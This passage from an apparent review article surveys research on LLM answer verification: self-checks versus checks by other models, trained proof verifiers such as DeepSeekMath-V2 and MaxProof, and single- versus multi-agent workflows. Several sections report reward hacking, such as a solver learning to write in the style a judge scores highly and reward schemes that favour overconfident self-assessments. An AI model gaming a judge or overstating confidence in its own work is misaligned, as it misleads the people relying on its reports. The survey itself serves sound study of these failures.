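In the broadest direct comparison, *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models from seven families on nine datasets covering logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. Models checked their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. The main comparison uses 21 models that had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and sometimes to reason at length.

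To measure how much a verifier helps, Lu and colleagues define

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − the solver's unaided accuracy

This is the improvement a user would get if the solver kept answering until the verifier accepted. It is more informative than the verifier's own accuracy, because a verifier that accepts everything can be highly accurate but has a gain of zero. With a for the solver's accuracy, the definition can be rewritten as

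verifier gain = a(1 − a)J / (share of all answers accepted)

so the gain disappears when J is zero, and it is small when the solver is almost always right or almost always wrong.

The researchers then tested whether verifier gain predicts real improvements. They paired 12 solvers with the same 12 models as verifiers and let each solver make up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more. The predictions matched the actual improvements more closely with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the formula assumes unlimited attempts.

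Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checks by other models in their family, and most from checks by models in different families. More accurate models did not gain more from checking themselves. They accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but a slightly smaller share from different families. Older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something from checking their own work, while Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing.

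One possible reason is that the newer models had already checked their answers. Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases does not measure how good the checks were. If the checks were good, the remaining wrong answers would be ones the model could not catch itself, so another round of checking by the same model would find little.

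Post-training had a similar effect within the Qwen families. It raised solver accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. Compared with their base versions, the post-trained models were better at improving answers from other families but worse at improving their own, because they accepted more wrong ones.

These results somewhat overstate the benefit of using a verifier from a different family. A strong model that checks its own answers has little room for improvement, while the solvers it checks in other families are often much weaker. For example, if a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of which model wrote them, its gain is about 7 points for a solver that is right 90% of the time and 26 points for one that is right half the time. Its cross-family gain could therefore be four times its gain on its own answers, even though it has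 no bias.

Lu and colleagues' analysis of similarity avoids part of this problem. They measured how predictable a solver's text was to each verifier, as average log-likelihood per token, relative to the other verifiers of the same solver. Across families, greater predictability went with a higher false acceptance rate (slope +0.459) and a lower gain (−0.183). If both are on a scale from 0 to 1, an increase of 0.1 in the log-likelihood goes with about 4.6 percentage points more false acceptance and 1.8 points less gain. Within families, false acceptance also rose with predictability (+0.238), but the gain did not fall (+0.043).

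The family labels are also imprecise. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model, but they count as a separate family. This could make the benefit of a truly unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

Gains also depended on the task, and were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions of fact. A model can quickly check a filled-in Sudoku even if it could not have solved the puzzle, but checking a fact takes the same knowledge as answering the question. On questions of fact, a verifier from another family therefore helps only if it has knowledge that the solver lacks.

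A more recent experiment found no benefit from changing families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same evidence about 300 real-world claims. Two roles proposed quotations for or against each claim, and an auditor judged each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to support. A program then derived a verdict or abstained. The verdicts were correct 77% to 81% of the time, and neither a larger auditor nor one from another family made them more reliable. Using an auditor from another family also didn't make the errors more independent of those made by a separate judge given the same evidence. The outcome depended on the auditor model and hardly at all on which models proposed the quotations. Since all the models worked from the same passages, an ambiguous passage may have misled models of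 every family.

### Stronger solvers make mistakes that are harder to catch

The strength of the solver complicates any comparison between same-model and different-model checking. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every verifier showed the same pattern, so this gap is not clear evidence that Qwen models accept each other's answers more readily.

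Much of this comes from the kinds of mistakes solvers make. Weaker solvers often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A stronger solver may overlook one case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the whole solution looks sound.

A good verifier can therefore remove most of the accuracy gap between a weak solver and a better one. On one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but the gap fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

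It also means that when a strong model misses its own mistakes, the reason may have little to do with having written them. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked olympiad solutions written by all three models. Gemini caught a smaller share of the mistakes in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions, which fits the idea that models miss their own errors. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, and did better on its own. All three verifiers, including Claude, found Claude's mistakes the easiest to catch. The medical-image experiment is better evidence that models accept their own errors, because its analysis corrected for how hard each model's mistakes are to catch.

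### When a weaker outside model does worse

When each of the solver's answers is checked only once, a different model does worse than the solver checking its own answers if it accepts fewer correct answers for every incorrect one it accepts. This is true no matter how different the two models are.

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and when it checks its own answers it accepts 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. About 70% of the accepted answers are then correct. If an outside model checks them instead and accepts 98% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones, only 62% of the accepted answers are correct.

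That outside model is realistic. The scores in *Hard2Verify* imply that Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of correct steps and 90% of wrong ones, so its J was only 0.09, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5. Weaker verifiers generally marked nearly every step as correct. Having Llama check GPT-5's solutions would almost certainly be worse than having GPT-5 check them again.

Weak verifiers can also reject correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers did this more often as problems got harder, while the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves for comparison, and on hard problems, 39.1% of these mistaken rejections contained an error in the verifier's own solution.

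Tan and colleagues directly compared the effects of model size and family. They trained probes to detect consistent errors in Qwen2.5-7B's answers from the internal activity of a model reading them. The table shows the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model whose activity the probe reads | Alone | Combined with a probe on Qwen2.5-7B |
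|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (the solver itself) | 0.825 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

Used alone, the two small models were slightly worse checkers than the solver itself, and both large ones were better. Model family changed the results by at most about 0.01, much less than model size did. Even the small models helped when combined with the solver's own probe, so a model too weak to replace the self-check can still be worth adding. These probes need labelled training data, and the same may not be true of written verdicts.

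A verifier doesn't always have to be larger than the solver. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how low a probability a second model gave to the words of a solver's answer. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this signal separated right from wrong answers with an average score of 0.73 on the same scale, compared with 0.59 for the solver's own uncertainty. The result did not depend on how much more accurate the second model was, and models of similar size from different families worked well.

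On trivia questions with open answers, stronger verifiers were more useful, but a different model's signal was not always better than the solver's own. When Llama-3-8B answered questions with a supporting text, its own signals scored up to 0.885 and Qwen2.5-7B's up to 0.875. These results compare the verifier's signals with the solver's uncertainty while answering, a weaker form of self-checking than reviewing a finished answer.

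### Changing the check instead of the model

If differing errors are what matter, a developer can also try to make one model err in different ways. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications and compared pairs of incorrect translations. When both translations were in the same formal language, they had the same wrong meaning in 25.2% of cases on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. When the languages differed, the figures fell to 21.9% and 5.7%, so on the first set the second language removed only about an eighth of the shared errors.

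Jin and colleagues instead keep the same model and change the question it is asked. When the model accepts an answer about a medical image, it then produces a rival answer without seeing the first. It turns the difference between the two into a narrow question about the image, such as whether a finding is on the left or the right, and answers that question with both candidates hidden. It then decides which candidate the observation supports, without being told which came first.

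Averaged over the five datasets, this lowered the false acceptance rate from about 73% to 40%, which is still high. It also lowered the true acceptance rate from about 84% to 62%, so J rose only from 0.11 to 0.22. That gain is larger than the 7-point difference between checking one's own answers and checking another model's, although the two figures come from different samples. For these models, asking a more specific question apparently helped more than checking a different model's answers would have.

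## Training one model to check its own work

Jin and colleagues improved a model's checks of its own answers by changing what they asked it. A developer can also train the model to judge its own work. If the training works well enough, a separate verifier may be unnecessary.

### Early attempts without training

The first studies of self-checking relied on prompts, and the results were mostly poor. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again using the review. On 200 school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on arithmetic, but its accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

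Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the true answers to stop the review as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5%, because it could no longer change a right answer to a wrong one. Without it, if a is the accuracy before the review, the review helps only if

(1 − a) × share of wrong answers corrected > a × share of right answers spoiled

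At 95.5% accuracy, the model has to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on problems that a program can check exactly: combining four numbers to make 24, colouring a map-like graph, and planning a sequence of moves. GPT-4 wrote a solution, checked it in response to a separate prompt, and received any criticism before its next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. This made results worse in almost every case, largely because GPT-4 rejected many valid solutions.

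Performance rose substantially when a program, rather than GPT-4, checked the solutions. Most of the gain remained even when the program gave no feedback and GPT-4 retried the original problem until the program accepted a solution. The gain therefore came mainly from the program's accuracy in deciding which solutions to accept.

Prompted self-checks work better in some newer studies. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to about 7,200 trivia questions. The model confirmed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it had few chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Letting it answer again raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

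*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks each answer in two directions. The model tests the answer against the conditions of the problem, then follows the reasoning forward from those conditions, and accepts the answer only if it passes both checks. Across seven model settings and 170 competition problems, this method was 13.5 points more accurate than the best earlier prompting method tested. The model had help from ordinary mathematical software, which did the exact calculations.

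### Why training might help

A model may fail to correct a mistake even when it has the knowledge to do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the reply / accuracy with the mistake in the message)

On average, 14 open models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the mistake appeared in their own reply than when the user made it. At that rate, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake would reach it only about 28% of the time when the mistake appeared in its own reply.

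The blind spot may come from a habit that models pick up from their training data. Tsui found almost no examples of self-correction in five common training sets. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89% on average, without any training.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concludes that self-correction can work with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning. The fine-tuning can itself use outside feedback that the model won't have after training.

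### A verifier that has to find real faults

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), published in November by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a detailed example. It describes a model trained to write and check proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which a proof checker such as Lean cannot process.

They began with the verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scored 0. The verifier reads the problem and the proof, without a reference solution, then lists any faults and gives its own score s′. If s is the mathematicians' score, a verifier that follows the required format earns

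1 − |s′ − s|

The verifier can earn this reward in full without finding the actual error. Suppose a proof wrongly assumes that n² + n + 41 is always prime, and the verifier gives the proof a 0 but criticizes a sound step instead of that assumption. The verifier still earns the full reward, and a solver that used its criticism would repair the wrong step.

To close the loophole, the mathematicians also rated the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used these ratings to train a second verifier. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The first verifier's new reward is the old reward multiplied by the second verifier's rating. On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the first verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores did not become less accurate.

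That rise may overstate the improvement, because the second verifier supplied both the training reward and the final ratings. The first verifier could have learned to write analyses that this particular model tends to rate highly. New ratings by mathematicians would have been better evidence.

### Rewarding an honest assessment

The solver needed separate training in self-assessment. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the trained verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the solver for both parts of its response:

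reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The proof score s comes from the trained verifier. The assessment score is (1 − |s′ − s|) × quality, where s′ is now the score the solver gives its own proof and quality is the rating of its written analysis. The table shows the reward when that rating is 1, which favors the solver when its claim is false.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver claims 1 | Solver claims 0.5 | Solver claims 0 |
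|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

For any given proof, the solver gets the highest reward by reporting the verifier's score accurately. It can't gain by writing bad proofs and admitting they are bad, because a correct proof gets at least 0.76 and a worthless one at most 0.24.

However, the formula gives the solver no reason to express doubt. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless. If the quality rating is still 1, the solver earns an average of 0.144 for its assessment by claiming a score of 1, 0.12 by claiming 0.5, and 0.096 by claiming 0. It therefore does best by declaring the proof perfect, even though it would be wrong 40% of the time.

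The solver also learns to predict the verifier's score, which may differ from a mathematician's. If the verifier misses a flaw, the solver earns the full reward for missing it too. Zhou's arithmetic experiments showed how far a solver can exploit a verifier's mistakes, so the verifier has to keep improving as the solver does.

### Scoring new proofs without experts

As the solver improved, its mistakes became subtler and took people longer to find. Shao and colleagues eventually automated the scoring of new proofs:

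1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a proof.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the second verifier's judgement is sampled several times, and the analysis counts only if a majority confirms it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault survives, it receives a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded.

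This procedure replaced human scoring entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its scores agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give the rate of agreement.

Repeated analyses help catch faults that the verifier detects only occasionally. If a single analysis has a 5% chance of catching a fault, 64 independent analyses have about a 96% chance of catching it at least once. If the verifier never detects that kind of fault, the flawed proof receives a score of 1, which is then used to train the next verifier.

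### The contest results and the comparison with separate agents

The final system is one model that writes, checks and revises its own proofs. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It then revises the most promising proofs using the analyses, for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one proof passes all 64 checks.

Mathematicians graded the model's proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of the six from China's 2024 olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The proofs that earned full marks had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually found real faults in its own proofs.

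These results show that one set of weights can be good at both solving and checking. The training depended on mathematicians' scores, a separate verifier, and a second verifier to check the first, so the results don't show that a model can learn to check itself without help. The developer needs the separate verifiers during training but can leave them out afterwards.

Shao and colleagues also did not compare the model's self-checks with checks by an equally strong model from another developer. They tested whether the model could pick its best proof from 32 attempts at each of 31 olympiad problems, and its choices scored well above the average attempt. But the scores came from their own final verifier, which might miss the same errors as the solver. The contest results are more convincing because people marked them.

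### Does learning to check improve solving?

Training a model to check its own answers might also make it better at solving problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. Each model answered mathematics problems, and a program compared the answers with the answer key. The model then judged whether its own answers were right and was rewarded only for correct judgements. The training examples contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so always saying "correct" would be rewarded only half the time. A comparison run rewarded the model only for solving problems.

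The table shows the average accuracy on six mathematics tests. In the last column, training switched back and forth between the two tasks.

| Model size | Solving only | Checking only | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

Training on checking alone worked about as well as training on solving, partly because neither helped the smallest model much. With majority voting, that model scored 52.2% on MATH-500 before training, 54.2% after training on solving and 55.2% after training on checking.

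Learning to check also worked less well on harder problems, which the averages do not show. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% on AIME 2025 after learning to check and 18.1% after learning to solve. After it learned to check, its answers averaged about 1,150 tokens, compared with 4,460. Chen and colleagues think the model had stopped making pointless checks, but shorter reasoning may also have caused it to miss some of the hard problems.

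They argue that learning to solve, by contrast, does little to improve checking. The smallest model correctly judged 45.6% of another model's solutions before training, 46.0% after training on solving and 62.3% after training on checking. The 7-billion-parameter model fits this claim less well, because its score rose almost as much after training on solving (from 64.5% to 68.8%) as after training on checking (to 69.5%).

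Both kinds of training used the same answer keys, so this model too learned to check itself with outside help. The alternating method also needs extra computation.

### Borrowing verifiers from other developers

In *MaxProof* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax used leading outside models to supply the training reward, because its own models were not yet good enough at judging proofs.

An earlier attempt with one simple model judge had gone wrong because the solver was learning to write in the style that the judge scored highly. MiniMax compared the judge's scores with those of an independent scorer. The share of proofs that the judge scored at least 0.7 and the independent scorer scored at most 0.3 rose from 2.9% to 8.0% during training. The proofs also grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and the share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%.

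In the next attempt, a program gave zero to obviously abnormal outputs, and a model rewrote the remaining proofs in a uniform format. Three verifier set-ups then scored each proof, using two different models, with and without a marking scheme, and the lowest score became the reward. MiniMax accepted that this would reject more correct proofs in order to accept fewer incorrect ones.

MiniMax then trained its own verifier on the outside verifiers' verdicts. Naming the same faults as the outside verifiers counted for 70% of the reward, and reaching the same verdict counted for 30%. This addresses invented faults without a second verifier, although the new verifier may also learn the outside models' mistakes. MiniMax trained a third model to repair faulty proofs and merged the abilities of all three into its general model, M3.

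In use, M3 writes 32 proofs, checks each one four times, and revises or rewrites the best for up to ten rounds. It stops early only if at least two proofs have passed all their checks, because it could have accepted a single proof by mistake. M3 scored above the human gold-medal threshold on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 USA olympiad with this method.

MiniMax says some of the largest gains in the search came from changing the verifier's instructions. The verifier had been filling in missing steps and giving the proof credit for them. Under the new instructions, the verifier had to separate what the proof states from its own inferences.

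### Rejecting a proof if any check finds a fault

DeepSeek's search and MiniMax's reward both give one unfavourable verdict more weight than several favourable ones. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied this rule on its own. A model checks a proof several times, and the system rejects the proof if any check reports a fault.

A majority vote is a poor way to find subtle mistakes. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of detecting a certain fault. A majority of seven independent checks will detect it only about 13% of the time, but at least one will detect it about 92% of the time. Rejecting a proof whenever any check flags a fault does cause more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a correct proof 2% of the time, at least one of the seven will do so about 13% of the time.

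The most efficient version checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first fault it finds. With up to seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini's true acceptance rate on 1,000 olympiad solutions fell from 91.7% to 85.0%. The published scores imply that its false acceptance rate fell from about 34% to 18%, so J rose from about 0.58 to 0.67.

The remaining 18% shows that the checks were far from independent. Seven independent checks, each with a false acceptance rate of 34%, would let through fewer than one wrong proof in a thousand. The comparison is rough because the later checks focus on parts of the proof, but the model evidently misses many of the same faults every time.

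Some of the proofs counted as wrongly rejected may not have been correct. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that human graders had marked as correct and GPT-5-mini had rejected. Ten contained serious errors that the graders had missed, six had minor errors, and in four the objection made no sense. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections made no sense. The rule therefore does much more harm with a weak verifier. These counts come from the researchers who proposed the method, and the samples are small.

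They also had Gemini 3 Pro write, check and revise its own solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 13 of 42 points without checks, 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the version that divides the proof. Like the 2023 experiments, this one used only prompts, but Google had already trained the model to reason. Each score comes from a single run on six problems, and on one problem both kinds of checking lowered the score from 6 to 4.

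### Whether a fresh conversation helps

A simpler way to improve self-checking is to have the model check its work in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote fixes for real software and rated their correctness. They rated a correct fix above a faulty one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% when they gave the rating in their next turn, and 89% when they gave it in the same response as the fix.

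Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias appeared when the code was presented as the model's own turn in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the code. Allowing more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The near-perfect rating in a new conversation suggests that most of the faulty fixes were easy to recognize, so the benefit of using a new conversation could be different for subtler mistakes.

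*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a much smaller effect. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review them. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. The model scored 28.6% in a fresh conversation and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation did clearly worse, at 21.7%.

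For the first of those comparisons, Song left out one run of reviews from the original conversation because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. With that run included, the advantage of a fresh conversation would have been statistically significant. The other same-model reviews also lack raw model output, so nobody can fully check them.

The follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), reports that two fresh reviews together found 42.7% of the planted errors, compared with 56.7% when a leading model from another company did one of the two reviews.

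A fresh conversation can only help with mistakes the model can recognize. Tsui measured the 64.5% blind spot with planted mistakes, many of them trivial. When the user's message contained mistakes that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In the list problem, a model that overlooked the second 5 might notice it in a fresh conversation, but a model that misread "at most" would probably misread it again. The models that Jin and colleagues tested similarly favoured their own wrong answers even in a fresh context.

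Hiding the solution as well has helped slightly. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a model wrote questions about the facts and calculations a solution relied on, then answered each separately without seeing the solution. The share of errors it caught rose from 55% to 59%, with no increase in false alarms.

A fresh conversation may also help after the model has found a mistake. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models playing the Game of 24 saw a wrong draft, correctly judged it to be wrong, and then tried again. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than with no draft, while some Nemotron models did better. Removing a rejected draft before the next attempt is therefore worth testing for short problems. For long proofs, the draft can be worth keeping, since DeepSeekMath-V2 improved many of its proofs by revising them.

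## Separate agents or one model at equal cost

Moving a review into a fresh conversation changes what the reviewer sees but not which model does the reviewing. A developer who replaces one model with two agents may change four things at once:

- the weights, if the agents run on different models,
- the information, if one agent sees text or has tools that the other lacks,
- the instructions, since a verifier has orders to look for faults, and
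- the amount of computation, because two agents usually write more text than one.

A fair comparison holds computation fixed, because extra computation can improve results without a second agent. For example, the solver reads the list problem correctly in 70% of its attempts. A workflow that calls it nine times and is right 85% of the time is much better than a single attempt, but the majority vote among nine attempts described earlier is right about 90% of the time with a similar amount of computation.

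### One model playing every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues that agents with the same weights don't need to be separate. One model can play all the roles in a single conversation. A program adds the solver's instructions to the conversation and gets a reply, then does the same with the verifier's instructions, following the order the workflow prescribes.

The proof relies on the fact that a model's reply depends only on its weights, its input text and its sampling method. If all three match the original workflow, each successive reply has the same probability distribution, and so does the whole exchange. The proof also assumes that tools always return the same result for the same input, and that the choice of the next role depends only on the visible conversation and the tool results.

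This is close to true by definition. It shows that calling the roles separate agents adds nothing, but the verifier's step may still be useful, since the single model carries it out too. The proof doesn't cover workflows that mix different models or use tools whose results change, such as live web search.

For verification, the condition about the visible text matters most. A verifier that has to solve the problem without seeing the solver's answer needs a separate context, even if it has the same weights. In the researchers' implementation, every role sees the whole conversation, so the solver's answer could anchor such a verifier.

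A single conversation can take less computation than separate calls, because the model can store and reuse its internal results for text it has already processed. Suppose a problem is 1,000 tokens long, the solver writes 2,000 tokens, the verifier writes 500, and the solver writes a 2,000-token revision. Three separate calls that share no stored results process 1,000, 3,000 and 3,500 tokens of input, or 7,500 in total. In a single conversation, only the 1,000-token problem and the short role instructions are new input.

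The researchers tested this with GPT-4o mini on six sets of coding, mathematics and reading questions. Two systems designed the workflows automatically: the earlier AFlow and the researchers' own OneFlow, which favours fewer agents. The table gives the plain average of the six scores and the total cost.

| Workflow | Score, separate agents | Score, one conversation | Cost, separate agents | Cost, one conversation |
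|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 78.9 | 77.7 | $6.28 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow | 79.0 | 79.4 | $2.14 | $1.71 |

The researchers conclude that one agent can match the separate ones. The OneFlow results support this better than the AFlow results, since AFlow did worse on four of the six sets when run as one conversation. The single-conversation costs are also estimates that assume ideal storage. When the researchers timed an open model, Qwen3-8B, on coding problems, most of the saving disappeared. AFlow took 53.5 seconds per problem in one conversation and 55.0 with separate calls, while OneFlow took 4.8 seconds in one conversation and 4.3 with separate calls.

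In a small trial, a workflow that mixed GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku never beat the best single-model workflow by more than 0.4 points. AFlow designed the mixture automatically, so the trial provides little evidence about a verifier that a developer chooses because its errors differ from the solver's.

### A fixed budget for reasoning

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same cap on total reasoning tokens and tested them on questions that require combining several facts. A single agent could spend the whole budget on one line of reasoning, while the multi-agent designs had to divide it. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

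| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Chain of agents, each doing one step | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Agents working on separate subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Two agents that criticize each other | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Several solvers and a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

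The design with a judge is the closest to a solver and verifier. At 1,000 tokens it performed worst, probably because each solver had too little room to reason, but at 10,000 it nearly matched the single agent. Although the single agent gained almost nothing from the budget beyond 2,000 tokens, no other design overtook it on average. The 100-token results mean little because neither kind of system could reason usefully in so few tokens.

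The single agent often used far fewer tokens than the cap allowed. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced roughly 220 to 290 tokens of visible reasoning per question as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a chain, although Tran and Kiela warn that their token counts for Gemini are approximate. The overall pattern had exceptions. On the harder set of questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a cap of 5,000 tokens, the two mutual critics scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. Telling the single agent to analyse the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%.

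Tran and Kiela explain their main result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent has in view, and M the messages that agents write from C and pass on. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message can lose information about the answer but can't add any. This assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of C, and it leaves out the work of reasoning. The text of a mathematics problem already determines the answer, so no information is missing, but finding the answer may still be hard. A verifier can help with that work without adding any information.

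Real models also use their context imperfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the context with random tokens, the single agent did better than the chain of agents, but at 70% the chain did better. Separate roles may therefore help more when much of the input is misleading.

### Six workflows against one agent

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison with less control over compute. In its test framework, BenchAgent, six published workflows and a single agent ran on GPT-4.1 and answered the same 3,302 questions from ten test sets, three times each. The researchers limited each agent's steps but not a workflow's total tokens.

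| Workflow | Who checks the work | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No separate checker | 76.65% | 23,713 |
| EvoAgent | Nobody; agreement among candidates ranks them | 79.70% | 30,037 |
| ChatEval | An expert told to look for traps | 74.94% | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | The two debaters | 74.69% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | Nobody; a controller assigns and combines tasks | 69.32% | 8,654 |
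| CAMEL | A "user" agent that gives feedback | 68.59% | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | A critic | 67.89% | 11,635 |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent, and it has no verifier. It writes several versions of the agent's instructions, collects an answer from each, and combines the leading candidates. The other five systems scored between 1.71 and 8.76 points lower than the single agent. AutoGen, the closest to a plain solver and verifier, scored lowest. Its critic has no tools and doesn't directly see the solver's full record of tool use. AutoGen also used only half as many tokens as the single agent, which may explain part of the gap. Token use can't explain ChatEval's lower score, because ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent.

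About two-thirds of EvoAgent's gain came from BBH, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles, where it scored 94.6% compared with the single agent's 78.3%. EvoAgent's recorded token use on BBH was a third lower than the single agent's, which is odd because it generates up to 16 candidates per question. Fu and colleagues did not fill in missing usage records, so its actual token use may be higher.

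Averages also hide large differences between tasks. ChatEval scored 85.3% on following detailed instructions, compared with 63.1% for the single agent. On the 30 AIME problems, however, ChatEval scored 4.4% and the single agent scored 48.9%.

In one ChatEval run on school arithmetic, Fu and colleagues compared the opening answer with the final one. The workflow changed 36 of 350 correct opening answers (10%) to wrong ones and corrected 6 of 21 wrong ones (29%). Because far more opening answers were right than wrong, the number of correct answers fell by 30 overall. Some of the new errors did not come from the checking. On one problem, the experts settled on the correct answer, 12, but the workflow then reported 10.

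The ranking changed again on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. Jarvis solved 46.7% of them, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used fewer tokens. When the researchers switched from GPT-4.1 to Qwen3-32B, all six workflows did worse than the single agent. These were single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

### Reviewing answers from a model that already reasons

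A review may help less if the solver has already reasoned carefully. Li, Yu and colleagues tested this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) with Pangu-7B, an open model that can answer directly or reason in writing first. In Reflection, one of their four workflows, one role solves the problem and another criticizes and revises the solution.

| Test | Direct answer | Direct answer, then Reflection | Reasoning first, no review |
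|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with awkward numbers | 61.7% | 67.8% | 65.9% |
| School science | 86.9% | 91.8% | 90.0% |
| Programming | 84.2% | 89.0% | 95.7% |

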